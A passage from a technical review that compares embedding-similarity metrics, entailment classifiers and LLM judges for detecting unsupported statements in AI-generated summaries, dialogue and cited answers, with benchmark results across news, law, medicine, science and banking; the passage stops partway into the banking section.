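As in VitaminC, the same claim appears with similar passages and opposite labels. Here, though, the passages differ in whether they contain a necessary piece of evidence, so these examples cover unsupported additions just as well as VitaminC covers changed facts. The rest of the data starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete the source sentences one at a time, and a model relabels each fact in the summary after every deletion.

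The two parts total 14,000 examples. For the main model, the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, merging the neutral and contradiction labels into one "unsupported" label. The same Flan-T5 network averaged 61.4% balanced accuracy on ten datasets after training on all of ANLI and 74.7% after training on this smaller mixture. SummaC's similar 74.4% comes from a different benchmark, so the two figures aren't comparable.

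Some systems split each generated sentence into atomic facts and check each one. With MiniCheck's main model, splitting lowered average balanced accuracy by 1.4 points and required two to four times as many checks, but it does show the user which part of a sentence is unsupported. MiniCheck also assumes that a single document can support each claim, and it takes the highest score across documents. If one retrieved document gave the number of participants and another gave the share who received the drug, the system would have to combine the two documents into one input to accept S₂.

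### Similarity for the search, entailment for the verdict

Checking every passage of a large source with a cross-encoder is slow. *Retrieval for Extremely Long Queries and Documents with RPRS* (2023) cites a comparison in which BERT took about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, because it had to process some 50 million pairs. With sentence embeddings, the same task took about 5 seconds. Grounding checks involve fewer pairs, but an answer of 20 sentences and a collection of 1,000 passages still make 20,000. If embeddings first select the five most similar passages for each sentence, the classifier has to process only 100 pairs.

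Similarity is better suited to finding the relevant passage than to judging whether that passage supports the sentence. The search has to find the passage that confirms or refutes the sentence. The swapped drug sentence has a high cosine with its source, which helps the search find the right passage even though it doesn't show that the passage supports the sentence. The search also only ranks passages for one sentence at a time, so it doesn't need a cut-off that works for every sentence.

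For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues built a system that ranked Wikipedia pages and then sentences by weighted word overlap, and used an entailment classifier to judge the claim against the selected sentences. Selecting several sentences lets the system combine evidence, which 17% of the claims need. For the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, one Wikipedia sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County and another describes that county as the most populous. Each sentence shares different words with the claim, so a similarity search has a good chance of finding both.

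*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes a more recent entailment method. A language model splits the answer into claims, the system uses similarity to select the most relevant passage for each, and a classifier trained on MNLI computes P(entailment). The suspicion score is one minus the average of these probabilities. In another of Cherif's methods, similarity also affects the verdict because the system multiplies P(entailment) by the passage's relevance score. A paraphrase with an entailment probability of 0.95 and a relevance of 0.6 would get only 0.57, so this method penalizes rewording, as similarity metrics do.

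Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, describe a fuller system, built at the software company Deepchecks around a classifier that accepts only 512 tokens:

1. Split the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens.
2. Remove titles, greetings and other text that makes no factual claim, using a small classifier. Otherwise the entailment classifier would tend to label it neutral and cause false alarms.
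3. Split the source into chunks.
4. Retrieve the most relevant chunks for each claim, choosing their number so that they fit into the 512 tokens along with the claim.
5. Compute entailment probabilities for the claim and its chunks.
6. Combine the scores, giving extra weight to low ones so that a single unsupported claim isn't averaged away.

The company's current version, which was not trained on RAGTruth, had an F1 of 0.83 when judging whole responses in that dataset. It uses a proprietary entailment model and other unpublished improvements, and a version with published components reached 0.72. The current version's F1 was 0.90 for question answering and 0.86 for summaries, but 0.72 for texts written from structured data. Gerner and colleagues attribute this lower score to the difficulty of splitting such data into chunks and to its scarcity in their training set.

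They rank the system, at 0.83, just behind a larger model trained on RAGTruth, at 0.84, but the two scores are averaged differently. The system's score weights the three tasks equally, whereas the other systems' scores pool all responses, and most of the ungrounded responses come from the structured-data task. Pooling the system's results the same way would give an F1 of about 0.78.

Every system of this kind depends on its search. If the search finds the supporting passage for 90% of grounded sentences, even a perfect classifier will flag the other 10%, because nothing it receives supports them. In Thorne and colleagues' experiments, selecting the right evidence sentences was the hardest part of the task. Gerner and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with noisy real documents, where a limit of 512 tokens leaves room for only a few chunks. They suggest newer classifiers that accept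 about 8,000 tokens, which would let the search include more passages and miss fewer of the right ones.

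## Comparisons on human-labelled summaries, dialogue and cited answers

Reversed findings and one-sided support are a problem for similarity metrics in principle, but how much this matters depends on which errors occur in real output. Two large studies ran similarity metrics and entailment classifiers on the same human-labelled examples. In TRUE, a 2022 benchmark by Honovich and colleagues, entailment classifiers performed much better on average. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) focused on answers with citations and found that the best detector varied by dataset.

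### TRUE's eleven datasets

TRUE combines five datasets of summaries, three of dialogue replies, two of fact-checking claims and one of paraphrases. The smallest has 235 examples and the largest 63,054, and the share of grounded examples ranges from 10% to 82%. Each example is a source, a text and a yes-or-no label for the whole text, so a summary with one ungrounded sentence is labelled ungrounded. Earlier studies had mostly correlated metrics with human ratings of whole summarization systems. Honovich and colleagues instead computed AUROC over individual examples, which is closer to a detector's task.

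TRUE's main entailment classifier was a T5 network with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI. It took up to 2,048 tokens of input, and its score was the probability it assigned to entailment. The similarity metrics compared the text with the source, not with a human-written reference. None of them used the cosine between sentence embeddings, so TRUE is evidence only about token overlap and token matching.

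| Dataset | Entailment classifier | BERTScore | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK, news summaries | 0.894 | 0.843 | 0.761 |
| SummEval, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.805 | 0.772 | 0.614 |
| QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.821 | 0.691 | 0.638 |
| QAGS, XSum summaries | 0.838 | 0.495 | 0.511 |
| MNBM, XSum summaries | 0.779 | 0.628 | 0.462 |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.864 |
| Q², dialogue | 0.727 | 0.700 | 0.659 |
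| DialFact, dialogue | 0.777 | 0.642 | 0.723 |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 0.864 | 0.775 | 0.511 |
| FEVER, claims | 0.932 | 0.633 | 0.518 |
| VitaminC, claims | 0.883 | 0.625 | 0.614 |
| Average without FEVER and VitaminC | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.638 |

The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because another of the methods compared, the simpler version of SummaC, was trained on them. SummaC averaged an AUROC of 0.814. A method that generates questions from the text and checks whether the source gives the same answers averaged 0.807. Averaging the scores of all three methods raised the AUROC to 0.860, so they make partly different mistakes.

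The ten-point gap between the entailment classifier and BERTScore is partly due to model size. With the smaller T5-Large, the classifier averaged 0.768, which roughly halves the gap. BERTScore also benefited somewhat from entailment data, because its encoder was trained on MNLI.

On PAWS, token F1 averaged 0.938 for paraphrases and 0.934 for non-paraphrases, as expected for pairs built from the same words. But ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, reached an AUROC of 0.822, close to the classifier's 0.864. ROUGE-L probably did well because back-translation, which produced most of the paraphrases, tends to keep a sentence's word order, while swapping words changes it.

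Some of the human labels are wrong, so even a perfect detector would score below 1.0 against them. Honovich and colleagues inspected 80 examples where all three of the best methods disagreed with the human label, and found that the label was mistaken in 35. In a random sample of 100 examples, they found 10 mistaken labels.

### Summaries that copy and summaries that rephrase

In TRUE, BERTScore came within about three points of the classifier on SummEval but did no better than guessing on the XSum part of QAGS. SummEval's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles copy much of the articles' wording, while XSum summaries mostly rephrase. Agarwal found the same pattern with later systems. The AggreFact summaries in the table come from fine-tuned models such as BART, and the others from large language models such as GPT-4. AlignScore and MiniCheck are the large versions of the trained checkers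 described earlier.

| Summaries | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, AggreFact | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.558 | 0.673 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, language models | 0.853 | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| XSum, AggreFact | 0.471 | 0.552 | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| XSum, language models | 0.601 | 0.684 | 0.726 | 0.772 |

On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, both similarity metrics beat both checkers. When a system mostly copies from the article, a change in wording is itself a sign that a sentence may be ungrounded. However, these two results rest on only about 110 and 150 ungrounded summaries, because few summaries contained errors.

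Agarwal also tested four sets of dialogue summaries, based on meetings, interviews and chats. MiniCheck beat BERTScore on all four, with AUROCs of 0.734 to 0.848 against 0.626 to 0.706. A dialogue summary has to recast many short turns as reported speech, so even a faithful one may share little phrasing with its source.

### Dialogue replies and the BEGIN exception

BEGIN is the only dataset in TRUE on which simple word overlap beat the entailment classifier. It contains sentences from chatbot replies that were supposed to be based on a Wikipedia passage. Honovich and colleagues attribute the result to an unusually large difference in overlap between grounded and ungrounded sentences. Average token F1 with the passage was 0.553 for grounded sentences and 0.207 for ungrounded ones, a difference of 0.346. The difference was at most 0.144 in every other dataset.

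The labels probably contribute to this. BEGIN has separate categories for off-topic and generic replies, and TRUE counts both as ungrounded. A reply such as "That's interesting, tell me more" shares almost no words with the passage, so a word-overlap metric can flag it without comparing meaning.

Ding and colleagues tested a larger version of BEGIN, with 11,466 whole replies, and left out the generic ones. An MNLI classifier scored 0.890 and MiniCheck 0.883, ahead of BERTScore at 0.799 and Jaccard overlap at 0.766. The two versions also differ in the chatbots and conversations they cover, so the generic replies may not fully explain why the ranking reversed. Still, token F1's success in TRUE seems to reflect that version of the data more than dialogue in general.

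People expect chatbots to make small talk, which entailment classifiers can mistake for ungrounded claims. One reply in TRUE correctly defined philately but began with "I've never heard of stamps", a remark that makes no claim about the subject and has no support in the source passage. Of the 62 dialogue errors that Honovich and colleagues examined, 10 were of this sort.

### The audit of cited answers

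Ding and colleagues compared eight scorers. Five were similarity metrics: Jaccard overlap, cosine similarity with each of two sentence encoders (MiniLM and MPNet), a fixed blend of Jaccard and the MiniLM cosine, and BERTScore. The other three were a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on MNLI, a classifier trained on FEVER, and MiniCheck.

Their main comparison used a benchmark by Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), *AttributionBench*, in which people had judged whether cited evidence supports a sentence. Its main test set has 1,610 pairs, half of them supported, and counts partial support as no support. The pairs come from four sources:

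- **AttributedQA** (230 pairs) has short factual answers with evidence from Wikipedia.
- **LFQA** (168 pairs) has sentences from paragraph-length answers to questions that people had asked on Reddit.
- **Stanford-GenSearch** (600 pairs) has statements from AI search engines such as Bing Chat.
- **ExpertQA** (612 pairs) has answers to questions that specialists wrote about their own fields.

Ding and colleagues added 2,150 pairs from *HAGRID* (Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of GPT-3.5 answers that cite short Wikipedia passages. They also included 4,000 pairs from VitaminC, which has short claims and evidence that differs by small factual edits.

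| Scorer (AUROC) | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| MiniLM cosine | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| MPNet cosine | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** | 0.750 | 0.609 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 | 0.628 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 | 0.793 | 0.596 |
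| MNLI | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | **0.800** | 0.811 |
| FEVER | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 | **0.894** |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 | 0.810 |

Entailment classifiers beat similarity metrics most clearly on VitaminC, where the three trained models scored between 0.810 and 0.894 and no similarity metric exceeded 0.628. TRUE's figures for token F1 and BERTScore were almost the same, at 0.614 and 0.625. The FEVER classifier's lead over the other two trained models may be inflated because VitaminC contains revised FEVER examples. The MNLI classifier did not have this advantage and still scored 18 points higher than the best similarity metric.

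The ranking of the eight scorers on cited answers differs sharply between AttributedQA and LFQA. The MNLI classifier came first on AttributedQA but last on LFQA, where it was barely better than guessing. BERTScore was second to last on AttributedQA and first on LFQA. In 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers, the one that did better on AttributedQA did worse on LFQA, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a complete reversal).

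Ding and colleagues also divided the variation among the 32 AUROCs for the four AttributionBench sources into three parts. Some datasets are harder for every scorer, which accounts for 61% of the variation. Another 35% comes from scorers doing unusually well or badly on particular datasets. Differences between the scorers' averages account for about 4%, so a user can infer very little about the next dataset from knowing which scorer is best on average.

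### Why one classifier fell to chance on LFQA

Truncated evidence does not seem to explain the MNLI classifier's low AUROC on LFQA. Evidence in LFQA averages 321 words and about 14 sentences, compared with 103 words and 4 sentences in AttributedQA. The classifier took each sentence and its evidence as a single pair of up to 256 tokens, so it could have missed supporting text near the end. But when Ding and colleagues doubled the limit to 512 tokens, its AUROC went from 0.531 to 0.527.

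Length could also matter because a classifier trained on single-sentence premises is poor at combining several sentences, even if it receives them all. Two comparisons suggest that length explains at most part of the differences between datasets. Within LFQA, the MNLI classifier scored only 0.06 higher on pairs with short evidence than on those with long evidence, whereas its scores on AttributedQA and LFQA differ by 0.37. On pairs with 89 to 180 words of evidence, it scored 0.934 on AttributedQA but 0.597 on ExpertQA.

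The MNLI classifier came first on HAGRID, though only narrowly. HAGRID's sentences are about as long as LFQA's, so entailment does not fail on all long-form answers. HAGRID's evidence is short, however, so long evidence may still explain the classifier's failures on other datasets. Ding and colleagues could not separate the effect of evidence length from the other differences between the datasets. The lengths themselves are also in some doubt, since Li and colleagues list an average of 515 for ExpertQA's evidence and only 141 for LFQA's.

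Other entailment models did not collapse in this way. On the same 168 pairs, the FEVER classifier scored 0.720, AlignScore 0.811 and MiniCheck 0.852. Li and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier from the TRUE project on these pairs and report a macro-F1 of 0.80, level with GPT-4. It wrongly accepted 1.2% of the sentences and wrongly rejected 17.9%. TRUE also reports that its ANLI classifier kept an AUROC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to one trained model rather than to entailment models as a class.

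Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), who labelled LFQA, found a similar spread among entailment classifiers in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*. They used SummaC's rule of keeping the highest entailment score over all evidence sentences. An 11-billion-parameter T5 classifier matched the human labels 82.6% of the time on average, and a RoBERTa-large classifier 72.8%. Human annotators agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. The classifiers' figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the test data.

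The way they collected the answers may also explain why BERTScore did so well. They asked language models 100 questions, sometimes with documents and sometimes without, and had annotators check every answer against a set of documents. Answers written without documents were often unsupported, and their counts imply that these answers supply about 70% of the unsupported sentences in the full dataset. Sentences written without the documents are also less likely to share their wording. If the 168 pairs have a similar mix, BERTScore may partly be detecting whether the model was given the documents.

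BERTScore's first place on LFQA is also less certain than the table suggests. Its lead over MiniCheck was not statistically significant. On a larger LFQA sample of 1,911 sentences, Agarwal measured 0.856 for BERTScore and 0.931 for the T5 version of MiniCheck. That version scored 0.859 on the 168 pairs that Ding and colleagues used.

A supplementary test suggests that relevance explains much of the success on cited answers. The test used a small cross-encoder built to re-rank search results, which estimates how relevant a passage is, not whether it supports a claim. It scored 0.867 on AttributedQA, 0.853 on LFQA, 0.836 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.580 on ExpertQA, for an average of 0.784, slightly above the main MiniCheck model's 0.774. Many unsupported sentences in these datasets probably cite evidence about something else, so a detector can flag them without judging entailment.

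### ExpertQA, doubtful labels and the LLM judge

Every scorer was weak on ExpertQA, where the best of the eight reached only 0.618. Three further models, including AlignScore, scored between 0.58 and 0.60. In Agarwal's tests, ExpertQA scores ranged from 0.515 to 0.635.

Some of the difficulty may come from the labels. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made across AttributionBench and traced 26.8% of them to a mismatch between the information given to the model and to the annotators, who often had the whole web page while the model had only an extract. In one debatable case, the annotators marked the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars* as unsupported, apparently because the extract left out her first name. The extract came from an article on that season and reported that "Pickler and her partner" had won.

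Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rate support from 0 to 1 for 120 pairs from each source.

| Dataset | LLM judge | Best of the eight scorers |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.904 (MNLI) |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.909 (BERTScore) |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.838 (BERTScore) |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.618 (MPNet cosine) |

The judge never scored near chance, and its lead on ExpertQA shows that the labels there contain some signal. It cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers, and its ratings can vary between runs. The comparison is also rough because the table leaves out the 15% of pairs for which the judge returned no usable rating. Counting each as 0.5 lowers its AUROCs by two to three points. But the judge received only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence (roughly 250 words), so it probably missed part of many LFQA documents.

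In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 pairs as supported or unsupported. They agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). They matched the human label about 90% of the time on AttributedQA and about 60% on ExpertQA. Ding and colleagues conclude that agreement between models does not prove that they are right. The models may make the same mistakes, but given what Li and colleagues found, some of the disputed human labels are probably wrong too.

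### Finding the right passage

The audit also contains a task on which cosine easily beat entailment. ASQA is a set of questions with long human-written answers and their source passages. For each answer sentence, Ding and colleagues pooled the question's passages with five distractors, the passages from other questions that shared the most words with the sentence. A scorer succeeded if it ranked one of the question's own passages first.

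The MPNet cosine succeeded 93.4% of the time, Jaccard overlap 77.5% and an entailment classifier 58.5%. The classifier was a DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, FEVER and ANLI, whereas the main comparison used a RoBERTa model. The DeBERTa model was tested on a smaller sample, but the other two scorers did about as well on that sample as on the full set.

This test measures how well a scorer identifies the passage a sentence came from, not whether the passage supports the sentence. ASQA's sentences often combine information from several passages, so no single passage may entail them. A classifier can then correctly give every passage a low entailment probability, leaving little basis for ranking them. The result therefore supports using embeddings to search for evidence, but not using them to judge whether a sentence is grounded.

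Cosine similarity is not always the best method for search tasks either. On HotpotQA, where short answers reuse the names in the question, the entailment classifier ranked a relevant paragraph first 97.9% of the time, compared with 95.9% for Jaccard overlap and 93.8% for the MiniLM cosine.

### Choosing a detector by its average

A developer with no labelled data might pick the detector with the best average on published datasets. Ding and colleagues simulated this by holding out each AttributionBench source in turn and choosing the scorer with the highest average AUROC on the other three. Their results for individual datasets imply the following choices.

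| Held-out dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average shortfall is 0.172. Using the MNLI classifier throughout would have reduced it to 0.112, even though that classifier's performance drops sharply on LFQA. Ding and colleagues therefore advise developers to label a sample of their own data and compare detectors on it.

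The simulation may exaggerate the danger, though, because one extreme result can decide the choice when the average covers only three datasets. Using MiniCheck on all four datasets would have given an average shortfall of 0.044. That is known only in hindsight, but MiniCheck also did well on eight other datasets. It came first on four of them and its average shortfall across the eight was 0.015, while the MNLI classifier's scores ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. MiniCheck's developers assembled the benchmark these eight datasets come from, so it may favour their model. MiniCheck's largest shortfall there, 0.099, was on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where BERTScore again came first.

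## Results in law, medicine, science and customer service

Most of the answers in those comparisons concern news or general knowledge. In specialised fields, sources are often longer and share a narrow vocabulary, and one wrong date or dose can make an answer harmful. The most direct comparison of similarity and entailment comes from law. In the other fields, researchers have mostly tested entailment alone or fed both scores into one classifier.

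### Small errors in legal answers

Trautmann and colleagues at Thomson Reuters built their test from the company's legal research tool. They collected 573 questions that staff had asked while demonstrating and testing the tool, along with the passages it retrieved and GPT-4's answers. Legal professionals had checked the answers against the passages. The researchers then had GPT-4o make small changes to the answers so that they no longer matched the passages, and kept several altered versions for some questions. The dataset has 1,558 answers averaging five sentences, and most sentences in an altered answer are unchanged.

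One question is when the duty to preserve evidence ends. In the original answer, it ends either when the case is over or when the party no longer has reason to expect one. The altered answer replaces the second condition with the party filing a motion to dismiss. Both answers are on topic and sound plausible.

The test set has 316 answers to 115 questions, about half of them grounded. Random guessing would therefore give a macro-F1 of about 0.50, and giving every answer the same verdict would give 0.33. The researchers used 162 separate development answers to choose the cut-offs and measure speed.

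| Detector | Macro-F1 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Character overlap | 0.379 | 1.5 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.493 | 1.2 |
| FactKB, a consistency model | 0.508 | 8.3 |
| HEM V2, a consistency model | 0.562 | 4.6 |
| HEM V1, built on an entailment classifier | 0.592 | 3.0 |
| DeBERTa entailment classifier, contradiction score | 0.600 | 19.6 |
| Cross-encoder fine-tuned on the legal data | 0.615 | 6.2 |
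| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | 0.712 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.755 | 2.2 |
| Claim-checking chain | 0.774 | 26.1 |

The claim-checking chain makes three calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. The first two extract claims from the source and from the answer, and the third looks for claims in the answer that the source's claims don't support.

Neither similarity metric was useful. Cosine similarity was right 49.7% of the time. The overlap metric counted shared runs of 21 characters, or about three or four words, so it mainly measured verbatim quotation. Its scores imply that it classified about 95% of the answers the same way. The ready-made consistency and entailment models did only slightly better. With 316 answers, the margin of error is five or six percentage points, so FactKB's result is consistent with guessing. The small gap between GPT-4o and the claim-checking chain may also be due to chance.

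Cosine similarity might have done better with another encoder. Trautmann and colleagues used Legal-BERT, which was trained to predict missing words in legal text but not to measure sentence similarity, and cosines from such models tend to be uninformative. A modern sentence encoder would be a fairer baseline, although the earlier tests on small edits suggest that it would also be poor at detecting a single changed condition.

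Judging whole answers also makes the task harder. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of grounded sentences, and the mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 41% of grounded five-sentence answers. The method of combining scores may also have lowered the accuracy of the DeBERTa entailment classifier. For each answer sentence, the system kept the lowest contradiction probability over all the source sentences. If one source sentence contradicts the answer sentence but another is unrelated to it, the system keeps the unrelated one's low score and misses the contradiction.

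Even the fine-tuned cross-encoder depended on cosine similarity, which the researchers used to produce its training labels. They matched each original sentence with the source sentence that had the highest cosine, usually between 0.8 and 0.99, and used that cosine as the target score. They paired the altered version with the same source sentence and set its target to one minus the cosine. This produced 558 training pairs. Any wrong match would have produced misleading labels. The cross-encoder's macro-F1 was 0.733 on separate sentence pairs and 0.655 on whole development answers, where it had to compare each sentence with the entire source.

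GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds per answer, less than any of the entailment or consistency models, although small classifiers are usually faster. But GPT-4o ran on a cloud provider's hardware and the smaller models on rented Amazon machines, so the timings don't show which needed less computation. More calls to a language model did not guarantee better results. RefChecker, which splits an answer into subject–relation–object claims and checks each against the full source, took 26 to 62 seconds and had a macro-F1 of 0.435 or lower.

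Wrong facts, dates and other details were the most common kind of error, appearing in 59 of the 75 altered development answers, according to the language models that classified them. The claim-checking chain missed 12 of these 59 answers and two of the three with misused legal terms, though three cases are too few to show a pattern. Since GPT-4o wrote all the errors, the results may not apply to mistakes that legal assistants make on their own.

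### Medical classifiers that disagree

Anyone who uses an entailment classifier has to decide which one to trust. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had language models judge health claims and write a short passage of evidence for each verdict. They used four entailment classifiers to check whether trusted reference evidence supported these passages. The table shows how often each classifier gave each label, averaged over 150 sets of outputs.

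| Classifier | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT, trained on medical entailment data | 67.2% | 9.4% | 23.4% |
| PubMedBERT, trained on MNLI and medical entailment data | 51.7% | 6.6% | 41.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3, a general classifier with two labels | 24.5% | – | – |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | 7.6% | 71.4% | 21.1% |

Depending on the classifier, a developer would conclude that the source supports two thirds of the passages or almost none of them. The differences between classifiers are larger than many of the differences between the language models that Deka and Singh wanted to compare. The full set has no human labels, so these figures do not measure accuracy.

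In a smaller human check, two biotechnology students rated 100 outputs and agreed on the level of support for 56. They considered 11 of those 56 (20%) at least partly supported. This share is closer to the figures from the two general classifiers, but it is only weak evidence that those classifiers are more accurate, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult and suspicious outputs and the students' agreement was modest (kappa 0.39).

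The two medical classifiers rarely labeled passages neutral, while RoBERTa labeled most of them neutral. Text length may explain this difference better than medical vocabulary. The reference evidence averaged roughly 500 words and the generated passages were mostly 50 to 80 words, much longer than the sentence pairs in ordinary entailment data. Deka and Singh found that short or formulaic passages can receive inflated entailment scores. A classifier trained on medical text therefore still needs to be checked against local labels.

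They also computed ROUGE-L between the generated and reference evidence, but did not use it to rank the systems. All scores were between 0.05 and 0.10, partly because the passages were much shorter than the references. Without human labels for the full set, these figures can't show whether ROUGE-L or entailment is the better detector.

A shared vocabulary also makes it harder to find the right evidence. In another experiment, Deka and Singh had biomedical classifiers predict whether evidence supports, contradicts or fails to address a health claim. The classifiers' average macro-F1 was 0.547 with only the claim and 0.692 with the reference evidence added. With abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, it fell to 0.386. When the original source article was known, the search ranked it in the top ten only 22% of the time. An abstract can use the same medical terms as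 a claim without supporting or contradicting it, and a detector based on similarity would tend to accept the claim anyway.

### Adding medical knowledge to entailment

A retrieved passage may also support a claim that is medically wrong. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, add a second check for such cases:

1. A language model splits the answer into simple claims, such as "ibuprofen may cause gastrointestinal bleeding".
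2. Three medical language models, trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts, judge each claim against the retrieved passages. Together they give an entailment probability p.
3. The system looks up the claim's subject and object in a knowledge graph, a database of relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This gives a plausibility score g.
4. If p is above 0.7 and g is below 0.3, the system combines them. Otherwise it uses p alone.

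The combined score is

P* = σ(β · logit(p) + (1 − β) · logit(g))

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), σ converts the result back to a probability, and β is the weight given to the text. In one example, the claim is that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition associated with aspirin in such children, and the entailment probability is 0.93. The graph score is 0.05, which lowers the combined score to 0.18.

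The graph can correct two problems. If the passages leave out the risk, they don't establish that aspirin is safe, so the entailment models misclassified the claim as grounded. If a passage wrongly states that aspirin is safe, the claim is grounded but false. Rejecting it is sensible in medicine, but the system is then no longer measuring grounding alone.

The entailment models had an F1 of 0.95 for neutral claims, 0.53 for entailed claims and 0.41 for contradictions, measured against GPT-4.1's labels. Their overall accuracy of 87% is therefore a poor measure of how well they recognize supported claims. However, they cost about $0.0004 and take about 0.3 seconds per claim, compared with $0.02 and 2.1 seconds for GPT-4.1.

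Ji and colleagues report that the full system agreed with human annotators on 69.8% of claims where adding the graph changed the verdict, compared with 63.4% for entailment alone. These rates add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if the two methods gave opposite verdicts on every claim, because only one could match the human label. The sample must therefore include other claims, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

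The graph helps more with some claims than others. When it changed the verdict on a claim about a drug's side effects, it was right 72% of the time. But it made the verdict worse for 23% of general lifestyle claims, often because of loose connections between concepts. The system uses word overlap and embedding cosine to match names in a claim to entries in one of its two graphs, but Ji and colleagues did not test similarity as a way to check the claims themselves.

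### Scientific claims

SciHal, a 2025 competition, used answers from a scientific research assistant that retrieved 20 abstracts for each question. The organisers extracted claims from the answers and had a language model falsify about three quarters of them. Experts then labelled each claim as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable.

Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, compared entailment classifiers fine-tuned on the competition's data with a classifier that combined cosine similarity and entailment probabilities. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, weighting each score by how often its label occurs.

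| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.58 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.57 |
| Cosine from fine-tuned SciBERT, plus DeBERTa's probabilities | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model given examples | 0.45 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned | 0.35 |
| Cosine from ordinary SciBERT, plus DeBERTa's probabilities | 0.34 |

The researchers never scored the cosine alone, so these results don't directly compare similarity with entailment. The best entailment classifier was also trained on the competition's claims. When SciBERT, which supplied the cosine, received similar training, the combined method improved from 0.34 to 0.51, so much of the original gap may reflect training on the task.

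SciBERT's vocabulary comes from scientific papers, yet as an entailment classifier it scored far below DeBERTa, a larger and newer model that had already been trained on more than 800,000 entailment pairs. Specialist vocabulary did not make up for those advantages here, though it may still help.

About a third of DeBERTa's errors on a development set were unverifiable claims that it labelled as entailed. Scientific answers often generalise a finding beyond the conditions of the study. One answer concluded that all water sources were likely contaminated with antibiotics, but the cited studies covered only engineered aquatic environments. DeBERTa, the combined classifier and Qwen all accepted the claim. The experts labelled it a contradiction, though "unverifiable" seems closer, since finding antibiotics in some water does not rule them out elsewhere.

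DeBERTa's weighted F1 was 0.75 on the development set, 17 points higher than on the test set. Much of the development set consisted of claims on which a language model and the first expert had agreed. The test set was harder because it included disputed claims that the organisers had asked additional experts to settle. A benchmark that keeps only undisputed examples may therefore overstate how well a detector performs on difficult scientific claims.

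Entailment did worse in a task on simplified scientific texts. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) split each source abstract into overlapping passages of 100 words and kept the highest probabilities from BART, an entailment classifier trained on MNLI. On 3,379 sentences, its entailment probability had an AUROC of 0.53 and its contradiction probability 0.50. An LLM judge reached 0.68, as did a combined detector that used cosine similarity as one of its eight inputs. Marturi and Elwazzan did not report a score for cosine similarity alone.

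The labels in this task may depend only weakly on the source. A BERT classifier that received only the simplified sentence had an AUROC of 0.65, well above that of the entailment classifier, which could use the abstract. BART also improved to 0.61 in a second version of the task, which did not identify the sentence's abstract, so the system had to search for similar passages. If the labels mainly measured support from the right abstract, the second version should have been harder. The low entailment scores are therefore poor evidence about grounding in science more generally.

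### Bank documents

Similarity did much better on answers from a bank's own systems. In *RAGulator* (2025), Poey, Liu and Zhong of the bank OCBC tested detectors on 386 responses about sustainability documents and 184 about credit policy. People had labelled a response as out of context if the retrieved documents did not support every part of it.

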